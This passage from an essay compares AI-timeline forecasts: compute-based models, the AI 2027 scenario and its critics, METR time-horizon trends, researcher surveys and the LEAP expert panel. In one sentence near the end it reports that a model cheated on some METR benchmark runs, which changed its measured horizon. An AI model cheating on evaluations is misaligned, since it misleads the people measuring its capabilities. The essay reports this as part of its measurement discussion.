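Made separately, the two changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years. Together they bring it forward by only eleven, because each order of magnitude removed from the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster.

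The larger of the two shifts came from judgment. Researchers can measure growth in compute and algorithms, though estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. But the forecaster guessed the 2.5% figure from within a range of 1% to 10%, based loosely on tests and interviews with researchers. The forecaster also had to guess the effective compute behind some current systems from the prices their developers charge, and kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation. Widening that gap to eight orders of magnitude would add almost two years, even if effective compute kept growing 12x a year.

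The forecaster also revised the late 2028 date, slowing the growth rates by hand to allow for limits on spending and building three scenarios with full automation between 2026 and about 2035. The average date was 2030, which is the one Alexander quotes.

Even using the measured rate of algorithmic progress requires a judgment. To reproduce progress of 3x a year, the forecaster kept the model's returns to research at 1.25 and assumed that research inputs were growing 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If inputs had actually been growing only 1.5x a year, the same progress would imply returns of 2.7. Both versions fit past progress equally well, but they give different forecasts for when AI does all the research. If the first doubling then takes six months, ten doublings take 35 months with returns of 1.25 and 17 months with returns of 2.7. To estimate how strong the feedback is, the forecaster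 needs to know what produced the improvement in algorithms as well as how fast they improved.

One prediction from the re-run can be roughly checked. In its central scenario, AI could do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, and Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development in August. These are different measures, so the match could be partly luck, but the guess of 2.5% for 2024 doesn't look absurd.

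### AI 2027 and its critics

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. They have since stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Alongside the scenario, they published models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive.

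The simpler of these models extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a set success rate, measured in human working time. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace programmers, and the model estimates when AI will reach it, allowing for AI speeding up research before then.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of these models. Among other things, titotal objected to a version of the trend in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, arguing that there was little evidence for this curve and that its shape largely determined the answer in advance. The arithmetic supports the second point. If the first doubling takes five months, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months wherever it starts. From a horizon of one hour, it reaches a month of work (167 hours) in 27 months. Starting from one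 minute instead adds only 11 months, whereas it would add 30 months on an ordinary exponential trend.

The team's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. This is a fair argument for some upward bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it is.

titotal also found that a graph the team had circulated didn't show the model's own curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error. It affects how well the forecast seems to have done: by early 2026, horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve.

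The team later found larger problems. With median settings and the accelerating curve, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the replacement model gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The team traces the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
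| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

The original model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. It also had a bug that made AI useful too soon. So about three of the five years came from errors in how the model combined its parts. A forecaster could have checked every input against the best available data and still missed these errors. The team says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

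### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The replacement simulates the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence in one model. Its first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The modellers extrapolate METR's horizon to the length they think this milestone requires, then convert that length into a compute requirement. This method differs from that of Bio Anchors, which based its requirement on a comparison with the brain, but the modellers still have to choose the length. Kokotajlo has asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years.

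The simulation then calculates when effective compute reaches the requirement. Limits on chips, money and recruitment slow the growth of effective compute, and help from AI speeds it up.

In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders can run experiments faster, but a company's compute is limited, so choosing better experiments becomes more valuable. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

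The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The team estimates b for a case where only taste improves. In the median case b is 1.2, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations, which means each doubling is shorter than the last, and 17% are at least as fast as AI 2027, where b was about 0.7. These values cover nearly the whole range in the table of doublings above. More compute and better coding also speed up progress in the full model, so even the median case moves faster than its b suggests.

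Unlike Epoch AI's tool, the AI Futures Model doesn't draw every component independently. In simulations where AI gets better at coding quickly, its taste also tends to improve quickly. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with a b below AI 2027's rises from about 17% to 35%. Linking components this way is better than treating them as unrelated, though the strength of the links is itself a judgment. The team says that only some of the model's values have empirical support and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

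### Where the forecasters overrule the model

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each run the model with their own settings, then adjust the result to get an "all-things-considered" forecast. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of an automated coder, which Lifland moved to mid 2032. One reason was that training data might become scarce in a way the model doesn't include, but the larger reason was that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes.

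Lifland had done the same with the AI 2027 models, moving a median from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But he also adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60% because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range on both sides. He felt intuitively that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, and he trusted this partly because an earlier scenario he had written almost entirely from intuition had held up well. He still mostly deferred to the model, which had already led him to expect slower progress. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates.

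These are hybrid forecasts, like those of superforecasters who work through the parts and then judge the whole. Helpfully, they show the model's answer beside the final one, so a reader can see that judgment added a year and a half to Lifland's date. Correcting for a known omission, such as chip design, also seems better than ignoring it to keep the calculation pure.

Correcting for unknown mistakes is harder to justify, because they could be in either direction. The earlier model predicted dates that were too early, which is some evidence that its successor will too. But the team had just fixed the errors responsible, and a forecaster could easily overcorrect because no formula sets the size of the adjustment.

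### What the extra parts buy

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight in about 15 hours, to see how much of the detail was necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes it. One equation gives the improvement in algorithms at each moment:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each researcher counts as two if AI does half the tasks and as a hundred if it does 99% of them. The exponent α reduces this effect, because research also needs compute. With α at 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.5-fold.

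The share f then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. Kwa also deliberately makes the model conservative by leaving out research taste and any acceleration in the horizon trend. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032, although the note also gives mid 2032.

Only two parameters make much difference to the date. The first, β, controls how quickly research gets harder. For the same research effort, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate in half if β is 0.3, and by a factor of ten if β is 1. Kwa considers that whole range plausible. The second sets how much effective compute must grow for AI to do a larger share of the work. Going from 50% to 99% of the work takes a 1,000-fold increase at one end of Kwa's range and a 240-million-fold increase at the other.

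An even simpler calculation, with no feedback, gives almost the same date. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% requires 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The model starts with efficiency growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that constant rate, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in late 2031. In a typical run of Kwa's model, slower growth in compute and harder research must therefore roughly cancel out AI's help.

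The feedback matters more in the fastest simulations and after AI has taken over most research. The AI Futures Model's extra parts are most useful in these cases, since Kwa's model has no separate stage in which superhuman taste speeds up progress further. Those parts also let people argue about specific claims, such as how much compute experiments need.

But they also make the forecast fragile. Kwa reports that one parameter, which sets how sharply the horizon trend bends upward, can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that replacing the upward-bending trend with a plain exponential moved his own date from late 2029 to 2034. Including the parameter would help a forecaster who has a good estimate of it, but without one it could make her forecast wrong by decades.

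Nobody has shown that the 25 additional parameters make the dates more accurate. Kwa wanted to test the simple model on earlier years but thought this was probably impossible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The larger model has the same problem. The two models broadly agree, but this is also weak evidence, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took most of the parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around.

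### Tying algorithms to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) connect the parts differently in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and get later dates. They assume that compute for experiments, rather than researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Under this assumption, AI that does the work of researchers can't set off a runaway improvement in software.

They begin with a horizon that depends on effective compute, and an equation for algorithms in which more experiments help and ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growth at λ ÷ β times that rate, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how fast ideas get harder. Putting the two together gives

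growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Everything on the right except growth in compute is constant, so if growth in compute halves, growth in the horizon halves too.

In a model with independent components, the same slowdown delays progress much less. From 2019 to 2025, METR's horizon doubled every seven months. Compute grew at about the same rate, 3.3x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, the doubling time rises to about nine months, and six doublings take 55 months instead of 42. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute, the doubling time rises to 14 months and six doublings take 84.

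Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is further behind and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. If the theory is right, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in every family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. This is reasonable support for a stable link between compute and the horizon, but it doesn't test the more important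 assumption that researchers, human or AI, aren't the bottleneck.

A simple extrapolation of the horizon would miss this slowdown. It would also have missed the acceleration that came first, since the horizon has recently been doubling every four to five months rather than every seven. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that March 2025 projections that assumed trends would simply continue had already proved too slow.

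### The forecasts of 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the recent burst of growth in horizons would probably fade, because developers couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace, but it hadn't faded by April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

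Most of the reasons involved new measurements. METR had revised its test, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that judgment alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

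In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. They later raised this estimate to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were well behind. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

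An average like this can hide the component that matters most. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data centres had pulled the average up. In a feedback model, everything after 2026 depends on that speed-up, so a scenario could be on schedule in most respects and still fail soon afterwards. An author of AI 2027 replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is a poor measure of how much AI helps with AI research.

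The time horizon was also becoming harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap for ordinary work. Horizons extrapolated from general capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 equals 20 months of progress, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the measurement of the trend.

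Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added other ways to set the compute requirement. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until programmers are no longer needed. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at which programmers are no longer needed at 20x. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

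Nobody knows the current uplift. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4x. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04x gives spring 2030 and 4x gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same date from estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had chosen the inputs for each before calculating the results. But one person's guesses about three related quantities can easily share a bias, as estimates of components often do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters.

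### The surprise of November 2026

In November the team got much better evidence about the speed-up itself. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

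In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, which put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, they had used their own model to estimate a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by that date, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's.

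Kwa's simpler model would not have predicted this either. Even with α at 0.35, the top of its range, AI would have to do 78% of research tasks to make research 1.7 times as productive, and with α at 0.2 it would have to do 93%. The simpler structure removed some sources of error but kept the assumption that research labour has a limited effect.

All the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had put his median for this at the end of 2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They got there by setting the full model beside several simple extrapolations:

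| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of AI on research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid 2028 |

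Keeping only the simulations that match the evidence is a standard way to update a model. The feedback structure makes this possible, since a single trend line can't show what faster research leads to. But here it discards more than 96% of the simulations, and the remaining ones combine several settings that make AI develop unusually fast. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may predict the future no better than the discarded ones. The team has looked for the cause without reaching a firm conclusion, and its forecasters sensibly didn't just adopt the February 2027 date.

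Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

All of this depends heavily on one estimate, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurements behind it. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the gain, the speed-up due to AI is only 1.3x.

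The 80% is also a judgment, and Tadepalli (2026) disputes it in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR didn't rule out that the extra compute explains much of the acceleration. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by 1.24x without any extra help from AI.

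Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports that made a large AI effect look plausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep using the latest models instead of an older one. That implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

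Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well short of the 1.9 it measured at Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the real effect of AI was probably larger than the survey implies. So the disagreement is partly about how fast Anthropic is improving and partly about why. If the cause is AI's own work, the acceleration should reinforce itself, but if it is compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model would suggest, the acceleration will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips at an unusual rate.

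Small differences here have large effects on the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes this point about forecasting exponentials in general, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The feedback models show which measurements would narrow the disagreement, such as how much compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments, but this is the kind of information a company is most likely to redact.

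Tadepalli also objects to a step that METR's evidence doesn't address. After AI that surpasses AI researchers, the AI Futures Model's next milestone is AI that surpasses experts in every field, and the model converts research progress into general ability using what the team calls a very rough translation. Many people who expect slower progress think AI will still need data from medicine, law or engineering that research on algorithms can't supply. Faster AI research at Anthropic doesn't show whether they are right.

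## Asking experts directly: researcher surveys and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Few AI researchers have built a timeline model, but thousands have forecast dates in surveys. The best-known surveys are those Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022 and 2023 at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Respondents give holistic forecasts and spend little time on each. The whole 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes.

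The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider what is feasible, not what companies adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other surveys set an easier target. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forecast dates from different surveys therefore don't always refer to the same event.

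### How the answers become a date

Half the respondents get three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate the number of years by which the milestone has each chance of being reached. The other half get three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability of reaching the milestone within each. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

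A pooled forecast curve mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. If one researcher gives an AI milestone a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the pooled chance is 50% and the headline date is 2040, even though neither researcher gives it even odds.

The 2016 results come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the later ones from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The last two columns give the years by which the pooled forecast reached 50%:

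| Survey | Who received it | Responses | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Half the authors from the same two conferences | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. The wider sample in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else that year.

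The forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less. Across 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for eleven tasks it moved later. Respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Researchers may also have become more optimistic about AI in general without changing their minds much about any particular ability.

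The 2023 survey also asked about the components of a compute model. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. So, like Cotra in 2020, they may have underrated algorithms. Nobody combined these answers into a forecast date, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

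### Two experiments on wording

The researchers gave different versions of their questions to random groups, which makes the differences between the answers experimental results.

One experiment compared forecasts about tasks with forecasts about occupations. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), they can presumably do every job too, so full automation of labour shouldn't become feasible later. Yet in 2023 the people asked about tasks put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, while those asked about occupations put full automation 93 years away. The forecast for occupations was later in all three rounds.

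The 2016 answers about single jobs have the same problem. Respondents who had studied in Europe thought AI would take 80 years to be able to replace AI researchers, and those who had studied in North America thought 124. The pooled forecast for every task, including those of AI researchers, was 45 years.

The cause may be the questions that the occupations group answered first. Before giving a date for full automation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs. Thinking about the hardest cases could make full automation seem further off, as support theory would predict. If so, listing some parts of the target, with no rule for combining them, moved the date by decades.

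But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, and the word "occupations" may have made people think of physical work or of companies replacing staff. A cleaner test would put the same list of jobs before the question about tasks.

The other experiment compared asking for a year with asking for a probability. In 2023, people who named the year for a given probability put the date with a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Both questions concern the same probability curve, and nobody knows which produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057, and a different mix of question formats would have moved it by years.

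The results suggest that many researchers have no settled view of when AI will reach this milestone, since the format of the question should hardly matter if they did. They seem to work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. Surveying more researchers wouldn't remove the bias that comes from the wording.

Comparisons between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because a bias from the wording should largely cancel out when the wording stays the same. Under either wording, researchers in 2023 expected AI sooner than researchers had in 2022. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

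### What the surveys have in their favour

Grace and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the wording effects are evidence against the accuracy of any single answer. But they argue that researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that the results should be one input among several.

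The low response rates are a less serious problem than they seem. A 15% rate is within the usual range for a survey this large, and the 2016 team found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between people who answered and a random sample of those who didn't. The invitations also avoided describing the content, so that people with strong views on AI wouldn't be more likely to take part. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom did have this problem. Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group was the most eager to reply.

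In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. Where people went to university has little bearing on when it will arrive, so at least one of those groups was heavily biased in 2016.

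I think the best defence would be a good record on the narrower tasks, but the forecasts on the mathematics questions were poor.

In 2023 the pooled forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI had done both by November 2026, when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics may be where the forecasts were furthest off, because AI has advanced unusually fast there. A full assessment of the forecasts would have to include slower areas such as wiring a house, for which the forecast was 17 years.

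### The dates available in 2020

When Cotra published Biological Anchors, the leading holistic forecast was still 2061, from the 2016 survey. Walsh's respondents had given similar answers, with medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Cotra's forecast of 2050 was about a decade earlier.

The difference in definitions could account for all of that decade, because a change comparable to the industrial revolution might not require machines that beat people at every task. The order was reversed at the early end of the forecasts, where the pooled survey reached a 10% chance in 2025, six years before Cotra's 2031. Averaging everyone's curves keeps the views of the few who expect AI very soon, whereas Cotra's range came from one person's weights.

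If transformative AI arrives well before 2050, Biological Anchors will have been closer than the earlier surveys. But by late 2023 the surveys' date was 2047, three years earlier than Cotra's original median, and the respondents got there without a model. Cotra had moved to 2040 the year before, mostly by lowering the threshold for calling a model transformative, so better measurement of the components doesn't explain her lead over the surveys either.

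### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to fix some of these weaknesses. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry answer new questions each month, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people stay on the panel, a change in the average can reflect people changing their minds rather than a change in who was surveyed. The outcomes of many questions will also be known within a few years, so the institute can find out who forecasts well.

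*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the panel's June 2026 results. The milestone was an AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of that person's non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

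Assuming that the milestone comes this century makes the date earlier. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 50% by the 80% chance that the milestone comes this century gives only a 40% chance overall by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which a straight line between the two forecasts reaches in about 2057. This is rough, because it combines medians from two separate questions, but the typical expert clearly doesn't think the milestone is more likely than not by 2050.

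### The scenario question

A question in LEAP's first wave shows how easily poor wording can undermine a holistic forecast. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panellists would, at that point, pick each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability.

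Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that a candidate will win an election with 55% of the vote should forecast a 55% vote share but a 100% chance of winning. Converting the panel's answer to a probability requires knowing how respondents expected their colleagues to vote under each outcome. If an expert thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10% would otherwise, her forecast of a 23% share implies a 19% chance of rapid progress. If she expects 90% and 20%, the same forecast implies only a 4% chance.

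The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. It defended the question by saying that it can score a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the institute could have asked the simpler question too. The data are still flawed after the correction, because at least one superforecaster on the panel misread the question and gave his own probability, and others probably did the same. The question about professional work similarly asks when most panellists will agree, so its dates may include some expected delay in reaching agreement.

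The critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. A co-author of the report, not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The list of scenarios may well have shifted the answers, as other lists do, but the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious in software.

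### LEAP forecasts that have met the facts

Several of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events:

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a hard programming test, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Best score on the same test, end of 2030 | 33% | Reached about five years early |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
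| AI substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance | Happened in November 2026 |

The programming test was the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. Panellists answered in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which meant solving five of only 15 problems. A reader noted that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Ability therefore rose less than the scores suggest, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

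On the Millennium Prize question, the median forecast of 60% earned a Brier score of 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% and scored 0.04 or better, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less and scored 0.49 or worse. Their scores differ sharply, but one event can't show who is well calibrated.

Early results like these exaggerate how much the panel underestimates AI. A forecast about 2030 or 2040 can resolve in 2026 only if progress is fast. Forecasts that overestimate progress stay open until their deadlines, so those errors show up later.

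The time horizon question is fairer because its deadline is the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

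METR's latest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons normally refer to 50% success, and the 80% horizon is several times shorter. But even if it were only a tenth of a 40-hour week, it would be four hours, which is above all three medians. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it was about 11 hours in November, longer than the eight hours that the median expert expected in 2030.

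These measurements are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that doubling times change by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Even with an error that large, the extrapolated 80% horizon would still be nearly five hours.

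A simple extrapolation of the recent trend would have done better than the panel here. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the recent doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours at the end of the year. The 2019 to 2025 average of seven months gives 3.4 hours, almost exactly the experts' median. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their answers fit the older trend rather than the newer one, which was already visible in the data.

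Cotra made the same mistake even though she extrapolated from a trend. In January 2026 she used METR's trend to forecast a 50% horizon for the end of the year, with a median of about 24 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, a full working week. By March this already felt much too conservative to her, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Both she and the panel gave the recent acceleration too little weight, in her case because she wasn't sure it was real.

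Forecasters made the same kind of error in an earlier tournament, underestimating scores on three AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The LEAP panel has also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment discusses that question in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and complains that the institute's summary left out important detail. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

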